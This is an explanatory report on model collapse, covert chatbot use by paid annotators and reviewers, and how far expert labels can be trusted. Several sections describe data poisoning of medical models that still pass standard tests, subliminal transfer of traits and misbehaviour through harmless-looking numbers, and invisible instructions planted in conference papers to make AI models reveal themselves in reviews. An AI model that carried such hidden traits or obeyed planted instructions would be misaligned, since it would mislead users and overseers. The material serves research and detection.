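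Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on stories partly written by another copy of GPT-2. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the model's improvement. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but that was a prediction from their theory. Linear regression may overstate the harm of contamination in a chatbot, because in linear regression every example affects the same rule. A generated page about holiday cottages probably has very little effect on a chatbot's knowledge of drug interactions.

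### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows forever, and the disappearance of rare data. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed collapse had been avoided. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

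Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely when developers keep real data and improve their filters. Some of them also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they are partly defending their own result, but their criticism of experiments that delete all real data is fair. They also expect models to lose some rare content, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly. The loss of rare content is the definition of collapse that matters to anyone who relies on a model's specialist knowledge, and it can happen while the model's average error barely changes.

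Most theoretical work from 2026 examines which conditions determine whether training on generated data causes model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in clean data mitigates collapse in half a dozen kinds of statistical model. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that the order of training also matters, because mixing real and synthetic examples produces the strong collapse that Dohmatob and colleagues described, while training in two stages avoids it.

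*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) treats the problem as a game. A generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid sentences. An opponent may mix the generator's earlier output, including its mistakes, into the examples. If some fixed number of examples is enough for every language under consideration without the opponent, the same number is enough with it. If harder languages may require more examples, the opponent can sometimes make success impossible. The successful strategies resemble the filtering that developers already do, such as ignoring text that matches a model's earlier output.

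Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, varied the share of generated text in 192 chains of GPT-2 models and found that larger shares did more damage. The proportion of distinct word pairs in the output, a measure of variety, fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Drawing the generated text from several models helped slightly when there was no real text and not at all when half the text was real. The web's mixture of chatbots may therefore offer less protection than hoped, although commercial models differ from one another much more than copies of GPT-2 do.

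### Medical notes trained on themselves

The most detailed medical evidence comes from experiments that He and colleagues published in January 2026. They trained GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and used it to generate the same number of new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the new reports alone, and repeated this until they had four generations of models that had never been trained on a real report. Because each generation started from a fresh copy, any damage came from the data and not from excessive training.

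They did the same with 790 varied clinical notes from i2b2, a public research collection. Lower perplexity means a model predicts real notes better.

| Model's training text | Unique words | Unique medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 18,970 | 656 | 17 |
| 1st generated set | 18,258 | 464 | 81 |
| 2nd generated set | 10,988 | 379 | 214 |
| 3rd generated set | 7,494 | 303 | 440 |
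| 4th generated set | 5,850 | 222 | 787 |

The word and term counts in the first row come from the real notes; the others come from what the models wrote. The first generation lost 29% of the medical terms but only 4% of the vocabulary, so someone who checked only the vocabulary would have missed most of the early damage.

Vocabulary size was even more misleading for 1,000 records of glaucoma patients, where the researchers used Qwen3-8B, a much larger model from Alibaba. The number of unique words more than tripled, but most of the new words were irrelevant. Terms that distinguish types of glaucoma, which doctors need to choose a treatment, fell by 78.5%.

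In the chest X-ray reports, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the researchers' sample by the fourth generation, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. Chance alone can't explain this, because even if only 1% of the real reports mentioned fractures, that would be more than 2,100 reports, far too many for random sampling to lose in four rounds. A likelier cause is how the models selected words. They could choose each word only from the 50 most probable, and their settings favoured the likeliest of those, which put rare terms at a disadvantage every time. Chatbot developers often use similar settings, so the problem isn't limited to experiments.

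### False reassurance

He and colleagues also trained a model that writes reports from X-ray images. Every generation trained on the same 9,781 real images, and only the reports paired with them were generated. Even with real images, less than 1% of the model's reports were unique by the fourth generation. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a dangerous condition, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection of pneumothorax, air around the lung, fell from 82% to 30%, and detection of fluid around the lung fell from 83% to almost zero.

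Two physicians then edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which generation of model had written each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65% from the next generation, and about 88% from each of the two after that. The decline is clear, but even the best model was poor. A doctor who had to rewrite more than half the text would probably stop using the software, so summaries from models this weak would be unlikely to fill a hospital's records.

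Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It reports that vocabulary in the X-ray reports fell by 98.9%, from 12,078 words to about 200, but that is a 98.3% drop. The 98.9% matches the model that worked from images, whose vocabulary fell from 8,186 words to 94. A composite safety score fell by 70% according to the text and 55% according to a figure caption, and the scores in the caption support 55%. The paper also says that the last image model reported pneumothorax in 95% of images and called 95% of images normal, perhaps because the software that counted findings counted "no pneumothorax" as a diagnosis. These inconsistencies don't affect the overall direction, which is the same in all of the datasets, but they are a reason not to rely on any single percentage.

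Training with no real data is a worst case. Hospitals keep their old records, doctors correct at least some generated drafts, and new patients bring new observations. He and colleagues acknowledge that they sped up the contamination, which may be more gradual in practice.

### Three remedies

The same researchers tried three remedies on a smaller set of 5,000 X-ray reports, again with four generations of GPT-2. They mixed real reports into every round, generated more reports each round, or filtered the mixture. The filter kept the most unusual real reports and the generated reports that most resembled real ones. The first model, trained only on real reports, had a perplexity of about 5.4.

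| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports after four rounds |
|---|---|
| No real reports | 211.5 |
| No real reports, growing to 25,000 generated | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, filtered | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Generating more reports made the problem worse. Adding real ones helped, and a mixture with a quarter real reports prevented nearly all of the increase in perplexity. But the model trained on that mixture used only 43 different words in its reports. Filtering raised this to 93, while real reports in the field use thousands. A model can evidently predict real reports fairly well and still write with almost none of their variety.

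The mildest mixture contained 25% generated text, close to the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the web. At that level, perplexity ended about 15% above its starting point. This comparison is rough because today's chatbots write much better reports than GPT-2, and people choose which chatbot answers to publish. Myakala and colleagues, who also worked with small models, found that contamination did not reduce accuracy when they trained a model further. They warn that discarding too much suspect text can do harm by removing good human writing with it.

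### Traits that pass through harmless data

A developer could check every generated sentence for errors and still pass on unwanted traits to a model trained on the text. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any response that contained anything else. They then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another test, the numbers came from a model trained to behave badly, and the copy began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions.

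The effect depends on the two models having the same starting point. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student begins with the same parameters as its teacher did, a small step of training on the teacher's output moves it toward the teacher, whatever the output is about. The traits generally didn't transfer between unrelated models. A web page written by one company's chatbot is therefore unlikely to pass on a hidden preference to another company's model. The risk is greater when developers train a new model on text from closely related models, which they often do.

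None of these experiments tested medical judgment. But if a developer trained a chatbot to be slightly too reassuring, then trained a sister model on appointment letters the chatbot wrote, the sister model could become too reassuring as well. This could happen even if the letters were accurate, and a test of medical facts might not reveal it.

### Small amounts of false medical text

Researchers have also tested the effect of planting false information on purpose. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced far less than 1% of a training set with false medical text. The resulting models made more harmful medical statements, yet did as well as clean models on standard medical tests. Those tests cover a limited number of facts, so they can miss errors on other subjects. The researchers' defence, which compares a model's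 statements with a database of established medical relationships, caught about 92% of the harmful passages.

Accidental errors should usually do less harm than planted ones, because they are scattered across many subjects and other pages contradict them. But there are fewer pages to contradict them when few people write about a subject, and language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other. If several chatbots leave out the same warning about a rarely prescribed drug, and their pages outnumber those written by people, the next model trains on a consistent false account, much as it would if someone had planted the error.

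### Why developers train on generated text anyway

Developers deliberately train on large amounts of generated text, and their models keep improving. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model whose training text was about 40% synthetic. GPT-4o wrote much of that synthetic text, yet Phi-4 did better than GPT-4o on some science and mathematics tests. Microsoft and other developers that use generated text, such as Anthropic, would have good reason to stop if it were always harmful.

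The benefit of training on generated text depends on how the text is made. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of ordinary web pages and generated text. With large datasets, a mixture of one third rewritten web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached a given level of accuracy in predicting text five to ten times faster than ordinary pages alone. Rewriting keeps the facts of a human source and changes the wording. Textbook-style passages written from scratch by a model did less well, and some mixtures containing them showed the pattern that collapse theory predicts.

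Microsoft found a similar limit when models trained only on synthetic data did worse on tests of factual knowledge and invented more answers, so the company kept web pages and other human sources in the mixture. A model can generate as many algebra problems as training needs, with answers that a program can check, but it can't supply the side effects of a drug it has never read about.

These developers also know which text they generated, and can choose its subjects, reject bad passages and compare the resulting model with one trained without it. When generated text enters the training data unintentionally, they can do none of this unless provenance records identify the text. Filtering helps with false statements, which a checker may recognise, but is much less useful against omissions, such as a missing drug warning.

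### An experiment at realistic mixtures

The evidence so far comes either from small models trained on extreme mixtures or from large models whose developers mostly measured average performance. To settle the matter, researchers would need to train reasonably large models on realistic mixtures and test them on rare expert knowledge. They could take human text from before ChatGPT's release and add pages that several current chatbots had written, some of them edited by people as they would be on the web. Four training sets would be enough to begin with:

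| Training set | Human text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 100 units | None |
| Replacement | 75 units | 25 units |
| Addition | 100 units | 33 units |
| Filtered addition | 100 units | 33 units before filtering |

Generated text makes up a quarter of both the replacement set and the addition set, but only the replacement set has had human text removed. The researchers would train several models on each set, because results vary by chance from run to run, then repeat this for a few rounds with new human text each time.

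Specialists would write the test questions, and the researchers would sort them by how many human-written documents contain the answer. The questions whose answers appear in only a handful of documents matter most. With 1,000 of these questions, a comparison of two models would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about three percentage points, assuming the models differed on 12% of the questions. The specialists would also have to check longer answers for missing warnings, which a multiple-choice test would not reveal.

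If the replacement models lost rare knowledge and the addition models did not, the harm would come from losing human text, and developers could prevent it by keeping their archives. If the addition models lost it too, generated text would be harmful even when all the human text was kept, and results from the filtered set would show whether ordinary filtering could prevent that.

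## Whether a buyer can tell that an expert did the work

A developer who pays pharmacists to write new answers may get chatbot answers instead, because a chatbot can answer in seconds a question that would take a pharmacist 30 minutes to research. Researchers have mostly measured this substitution among crowd workers, who do small online tasks for low pay and usually need no qualifications.

### Crowd workers and the people who hire them

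The best-known estimate of chatbot use by crowd workers dates from June 2023. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on summaries by ChatGPT. Depending on the confidence threshold, it classified 15 to 21 of the 46 new summaries as model-written, which gives the often-quoted range of 33% to 46%. With so few summaries, the higher figure could be anywhere from 31% to 61%. Chatbots are also unusually well suited to summarising, and both chatbots and people's habits have changed since, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

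Later estimates depend heavily on the method. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) used several OpenAI models to judge whether a person had written each answer to an open survey question. GPT-3.5 flagged 31% of answers as AI-generated in three surveys from after ChatGPT's release, compared with 6% in four earlier ones. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the earlier answers, though people must have written almost all of them. When the researchers instead compared the later answers with ones they had generated using AI, only 2% to 3% were close matches.

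Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). One hundred had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those had seen workers use LLMs. The survey doesn't show what share of the answers this affected. The count of 44 could be too high for researchers in general, because people who have had this problem were probably keener to respond, or too low, because some of the other 56 may not have looked. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

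Most of the signs these 44 researchers relied on were subjective. Twenty-eight mentioned an AI-like style, and 28 mentioned answers that arrived too fast. About a third noticed leftover formatting codes, or very similar answers from several workers. Only five used a detector, and nine learned of AI use from the workers themselves.

Twenty-five researchers excluded the suspect answers, 12 kept them with a label and 11 set them aside for separate analysis. Six kept them without any special treatment, so anyone who reuses those datasets may mistake generated answers for human ones. The counts overlap because some researchers used more than one approach.

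### Dismissals among OpenAI's contractors

Companies that sell human judgments to AI developers have the same problem. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the technology news site 404 Media, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several possible answers.

A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that employers had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for getting AI to do the work. One contractor shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". That remark doesn't give a rate, but it suggests that a ban and the threat of dismissal are not enough to stop the practice.

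Other contractors check the work. Their instructions forbid GPTZero and every other detector because "they are not reliable", which is reasonable given how badly detectors handle short and mixed text. Instead, reviewers are told to look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion, and to judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a worker what made them suspicious, since that would make cheating easier to hide. But human readers aren't reliable either, and an honest contractor who often uses dashes can't answer an accusation without knowing the reason for it.

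Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects, and that it removes any expert as soon as it confirms a violation.

A contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random, or deliberately picking the worst one to sabotage the training. Those labels were worthless, but no check for AI use would find them because a human made them. A buyer therefore has to check for care as well as authorship.

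### What qualified reviewers do under a ban

Very little public research measures how often paid doctors or lawyers use models when a contract forbids it. The closest evidence comes from unpaid experts. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied the reviewers for ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Some reviewers had to work without any language model. Others could use one to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Three ways of measuring model use under the ban gave very different answers:

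| Method | Model use under the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the papers | About 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram's detector | About 48% of reviews, generated or mixed |

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the hidden instructions worked. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added text to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any model to use both phrases in its review. The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model, and the organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by some of them. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews covered by the ban at 1 in 10,000.

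Hidden prompts give very strong evidence against the people they catch, but they catch only those who upload the file to an AI model and paste the result. Reviewers could read about the trick online for almost the whole review period. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes one critic who called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that doesn't address peer review's bigger problems, and Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, who called them "viable and feasible". For a buyer of labels, they are useful only as an easy first check.

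The survey figure is probably the most useful of the three. Few people would confess to a violation they hadn't committed, and the survey left out everyone the organisers had caught. The detector's figure is less certain because it may include human reviews that a model only polished, though the ban covered polishing too.

Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial. Among reviewers willing to work under either rule, the ban on using models raised the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human from 35% to 48%. On papers with reviewers from both groups, the two groups' average scores were almost identical. This doesn't rule out harm to judgments from model use, because the ban changed how only about one review in eight was written, which would dilute any effect. The trial could have missed a difference of up to 0.07 points between the groups. Dividing that by 0.13, the share of reviews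 the ban changed, shows that using a model could still move a reviewer's score by just over half a point on the six-point scale.

These percentages may not apply to paid pharmacists. Reviewers who had broken the rules often blamed their workload, lack of time or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. A paid expert who breaks the rules can lose her income if she is caught, but she may earn more by working faster.

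### Scoring a choice that has no style

A one-word verdict such as "unsafe" has no style to examine, so Zhang and colleagues look for patterns in how workers' answers agree. Their method is a form of peer prediction, which scores a worker by how well her answers predict her colleagues' answers, so the buyer doesn't need an answer key.

Older versions have a weakness here, because two workers who paste questions into the same chatbot agree almost perfectly and score very well. The new version measures only the agreement that a model's answers can't account for. Suppose pharmacists have to judge whether pairs of drugs are safe to take together. The buyer would do the following:

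1. Have a model answer every question, and sort the questions into a "safe" pile and an "unsafe" pile according to its answers.
2. Take a question from one pile that the worker and a colleague both answered, and record 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.
3. Take a different question from the same pile, and record 1 if the colleague's answer to it matches the worker's answer to the first question.
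4. Subtract the second number from the first, average the result over many questions, and combine the piles in proportion to their size.

The third step stops a worker from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. When there are more than two options, two answers count as agreeing if they occur together on the same question more often than they would by chance.

Now suppose that 80% of the pairs in the "safe" pile really are safe. The pharmacists are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them give the same answer to a question if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Each pharmacist answers "safe" to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the pile, so their answers to two different questions match 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the time. The score is 0.82 − 0.615, or about 0.205.

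If a worker copies the model, she answers "safe" to every question in this pile. Her colleague answers "safe" 74% of the time, so their answers match 74% of the time whether they are answering the same question or different ones. Because the match rate is the same in both cases, her score is zero, even though 80% of her answers are correct. If she copies 40% of her answers and works out the rest, she scores 60% of the 0.205 she would get without copying, or 0.123.

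Zhang and colleagues tested the method on existing labels by replacing some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied a model, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. On 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, an honest worker outscored a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for an older method that ignored the model's answers. The improvement was smaller for labels on toxic comments, from 89% to 91%. Some of the supposedly honest workers may have been real cheats, which would make the method look worse than it is. Because the method still misranked roughly one pair of workers in seven in the chatbot test, a buyer should treat a low score as a reason to recheck someone's work rather than dismiss them.

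### Where the score breaks down

Zhang and colleagues proved that honest work does better than every kind of cheating, to within a small error, if the answers the buyer gets from a model account for nearly everything that copied answers share with each other and with the truth. This condition failed in their tests. Even when the buyer and the cheats used the same model, its separate answers to a question were still related in ways that the buyer's answer from the model didn't explain.

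A weaker condition did hold when the buyer used the same model as the cheats. The condition is that, after accounting for the model's answers, two people's answers share more information with each other than a copied answer shares with a person's answer or another copied answer. But this protects the buyer only if workers either answer each question honestly or make no effort on it. It doesn't cover a pharmacist who forms her own opinion, asks a chatbot and then combines the two, for instance by answering "unsafe" if either gives reason for doubt. The researchers built a case in which two workers who did this outscored honest ones, and concluded that catching such strategies might take a large number of verified answers.

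They regard such blending as complex and impractical, which seems optimistic. A busy professional might ask a chatbot for a second opinion, and one ICML reviewer admitted having sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

The buyer also has to guess which model the workers use. If two workers copy a different model, which is right about 90% of the "safe" pile and makes its own mistakes, their answers always match on the same question and match 61.5% of the time on different questions. They score 0.385, nearly twice what two honest pharmacists get. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with each likely model and keeping the lowest score, which helps if the right model is on the list. Their experiments used five models, including GPT-4, that are now well out of date.

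The score also shrinks as the buyer's model improves. For yes-or-no questions like these, it is

2s(1 − s)(2a − 1)²

where *s* is the share of the pile that the model got right and *a* is the pharmacists' accuracy. The table keeps *a* at 90%. Its last column gives the approximate number of questions that would separate a pharmacist from a copier as clearly as 100 questions do in the first row, with one comparison per question.

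| Model's accuracy on the pile | Honest score | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.205 | 100 |
| 95% | 0.061 | 700 |
| 98% | 0.025 | 3,500 |
| 100% | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the pharmacists know nothing that the model doesn't, and every disagreement with it is their mistake. A buyer who only wants correct answers then has no reason to hire them. They are still worth hiring as an independent check on the model, but the buyer will need another way to verify that they did the work.

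### Supervision, logs and trick questions

Simple deterrents help a little. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2023 experiment in which 720 workers received different instructions and obstacles. Asking workers directly not to use a model and showing them the text as an image, which they couldn't copy, cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. But the request seemed to make human work worse, since summaries that appeared to be human contained fewer of the essential keywords when workers had received it. Only 11 of the 31 workers whose timing or pasted text clearly showed model use admitted it. The image is a weaker obstacle today because a worker can photograph the screen and have a chatbot read it.

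Cheating is harder in a supervised session. The pharmacist works on a computer that the buyer provides, with only the approved references, while a supervisor watches in the room or by video. One researcher told Velutharambath and colleagues that they now preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with three pharmacists each, the pharmacists worked for a total of 1,500 hours. If one supervisor on the same pay watches ten pharmacists at a time, supervision adds 150 hours and about $19,000 to the $190,000 bill. Travel and rooms would cost extra, and some good specialists would refuse to work this way. For a gold set of 200 labels, which takes about 100 hours, supervision is probably worth the trouble.

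Suppliers can also record how an expert reached an answer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language feature about people who train AI, describes a writer, Katya, who had to install monitoring software on her computer to work for Mercor. Such software could record which references an expert opened, how long she spent on them and whether she pasted anything. In an earlier part of the 2023 research, the classifier attributed 55% of summaries to a model when workers had copied text, against 9% when they hadn't. Logs can therefore help detect model use, but they won't show any pasting if an expert reads a model's answer on her phone and types it in.

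Monitoring greatly reduces experts' privacy. Software on a doctor's own laptop might capture patients' records or private messages, and a camera records her home. This material can also be stolen, as interview recordings and facial biometrics were from Mercor. A supplier can reduce these risks by logging only what happens inside the labelling program and deleting recordings once a reviewer has checked the work.

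A buyer can test workers without collecting personal information by mixing in questions with verified answers, called hidden gold items. Ordinary gold items reveal guessing and sabotage, but a worker who copies answers from a good model will pass them. To catch copying, the buyer needs questions that experts usually get right and popular models usually get wrong. Recently revised guidelines are a good source of these questions.

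Suppose a careful pharmacist misses 10% of these trick questions and a model misses 90%. The buyer includes ten of them and investigates anyone who misses five or more. This will catch nearly every worker who copies all her answers from the model, but it will also flag about one careful pharmacist in 600. A worker who copies only 30% of her answers has about a 23% chance of being flagged. The questions also stop working when models improve or when workers share information about them. In 2018, Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini showed how crowd workers can identify reused gold questions by pooling what they have seen.

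A short conversation can test understanding more directly. A senior pharmacist picks three of the worker's recent answers and asks what would change them, such as an ulcer or a drug that protects the stomach. A worker who only pasted the question into a chatbot will struggle, though one who studied the chatbot's explanation may not. If 30 pharmacists share the work, a 20-minute call with each would add about $2,500 at the same pay and margin. Nobody needs to record the call, but it should happen within a few days of the answers, before honest experts forget their reasons.

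Pay affects how carefully people work as well as how many apply. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that higher pay per task led crowd workers to do more tasks but not better ones. In a 2015 study by Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues, bonuses for good work improved quality on a proofreading task, where extra effort made a difference. Paying pharmacists by the hour removes the direct reward for speed, but a pharmacist could still copy an answer in a minute and bill for thirty. A bonus for doing well on hidden items would discourage this better. A bonus for agreeing with the majority would be a mistake, because workers who copy the same model agree with each other.

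### When AI help is acceptable

Many buyers don't need a complete ban. Velutharambath and colleagues asked when crowd workers could acceptably use a model, and 61 of the 120 people who answered described situations where some help would be fine, most often polishing language. Only 14 said it was never acceptable. A pharmacist who writes in her second language could reasonably have a model correct her explanation if she checks that it hasn't changed her meaning.

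Whether an expert can use a model depends on what the label is for. If a developer wants good training answers, a pharmacist might start from a model's draft, as long as she verifies it and discloses the help. If the label will go into a gold set that checks a model, she has to reach her verdict without one, because copying a model's answer, even accurately, would hide the errors she was hired to find. Using another company's model is not safe either, since models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

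Rules that allow reviewers limited help from a language model are difficult to enforce. At ICML, 36.5% of the reviewers who were allowed to use a model for some purposes reported at least one use that the rules explicitly forbade, such as asking it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reports that most conferences still rely mainly on reviewers' own word. ICLR's disclosure requirement at least gives honest reviewers a clear rule to follow.

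A buyer of labels has more control than a conference does, and can require the pharmacist to submit her verdict before the labelling program gives her access to a model. She may then revise the verdict, and the program saves both versions with timestamps. The first is her independent judgment, provided she hasn't already consulted a model on her phone, and the second may be more accurate. Comparing the two also shows the buyer how often the pharmacist changes her verdict after consulting the model.

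Some ICML reviewers proposed that the conference supply its own approved model and log how people use it. Suppliers could do the same. People would then disclose their AI use more honestly than they do when suppliers dismiss everyone who admits to it. Suppliers would still have to punish people who lie, or disclosing AI use would have no advantage over hiding it.

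## How far experts' own labels can be trusted

A supervised session can show that a pharmacist reached her own verdict, but she may still be wrong. Protecting archives, marking generated text, paying experts and maintaining a small gold set are worth the trouble only if genuine expert judgments are mostly correct. This is difficult to check directly, because a developer who had the right answers wouldn't need the pharmacist. Researchers therefore usually measure how often two experts agree.

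### Agreement among physicians

OpenAI had 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, write the criteria for HealthBench. It also tested whether physicians apply criteria the same way. Each physician read a conversation and a chatbot's answer, then marked a single criterion as met or not met, such as whether the answer recommended emergency care when it was needed.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, made by 186 of the physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. The rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals and 30.0% for criteria about asking the user for more information. GPT-4.1, which grades the test, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

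Most cases had only two graders, who could easily agree by chance because most criteria were met. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. The table shows 100 cases at roughly HealthBench's overall rates.

| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 66 | 11 |
| First physician: not met | 11 | 12 |

The two agree on 78 cases, and each marks 77 as met. If they had handed out those marks at random, both would have chosen "met" 0.77² = 59.3% of the time and "not met" 0.23² = 5.3% of the time, so they would have agreed on 64.6% of cases. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

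κ = (0.780 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.38

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the physicians had marked half the criteria as met and still agreed on 78%, kappa would be 0.56. Comparing kappas from tests with very different pass rates is therefore risky.

Doctors disagree about as much in their ordinary work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists gave the expected diagnosis for 75.3% of breast biopsies, but for only 48% of those with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). In another study, kappa for major depression was 0.28, even though the psychiatrists used the same written criteria.

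Excluding the strictest and most lenient graders would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points. Developers might reduce it more by including details such as the patient's age and other drugs in the question. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of clear cases and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was unsettled. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

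Some of the remaining disagreement may come from doctors who would grade the same case differently a second time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so its data can't be used to measure this. In another study, pathologists who reread biopsies with atypia repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The HealthBench figures cover 34 criteria that the test reuses across conversations. They don't directly show how far physicians would accept the tens of thousands of criteria that colleagues wrote for individual conversations. I expect more disagreement about those.

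### Agreement among lawyers

Akyürek and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.589 between two experts grading answers on law and finance. Lawyers sometimes agree much less on routine work. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two professional teams decide which of 5,000 company documents were relevant to a government request. The teams agreed on about 70% of the documents. Each marked roughly a quarter as relevant, so they would have agreed on about 61% by chance, and their kappa was about 0.24.

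Judges also differ. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. If a model were trained on those rulings, its training labels would partly reflect which judge each applicant happened to get.

Even experts who agree can share a mistake, so researchers also need to audit the answers themselves.

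### Errors in tests that experts wrote

Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The exam includes only questions that leading models failed, which makes errors in its answer key more likely, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys and the models can answer 80% of the others. Out of 1,000 submissions, 190 questions with correct keys remain, along with nearly all 50 with wrong keys, so wrong keys make up about 21% of the test.

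Reviewers could easily have missed these errors. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) did not expect them to verify every solution in full. One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, checked the official standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that a pharmacist must use an opened ampoule immediately.

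FutureHouse found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Later audits covered physics (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026) and the whole test (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, *HLE-Verified*, 2026).

| Audit | Questions | Result |
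|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | 29% wrong or misleading |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole test, from samples | 15.4% disputed by experts |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% disputed, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | 16 answers incorrect or unphysical |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

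The gap between 18% and 25% comes from the audit's rules. In several cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that supported the answer, so counting every objection would have marked some good questions as bad. The 1,143 revisions also overstate the number of wrong answers, since some corrected only the wording or the explanation.

Zhai and colleagues had two teams of experts independently propose a correction for each faulty question, and another group of experts chose between the proposals or combined them. Eight models then scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. This suggests that the original test had penalised many right answers. But models had also helped to check the questions, so some of the new answers may repeat mistakes the models share.

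The makers of Humanity's Last Exam have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides it into 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Refinement matters more as models improve. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 85%, and its score doesn't distinguish it from a model that gets 15% of a clean test wrong.

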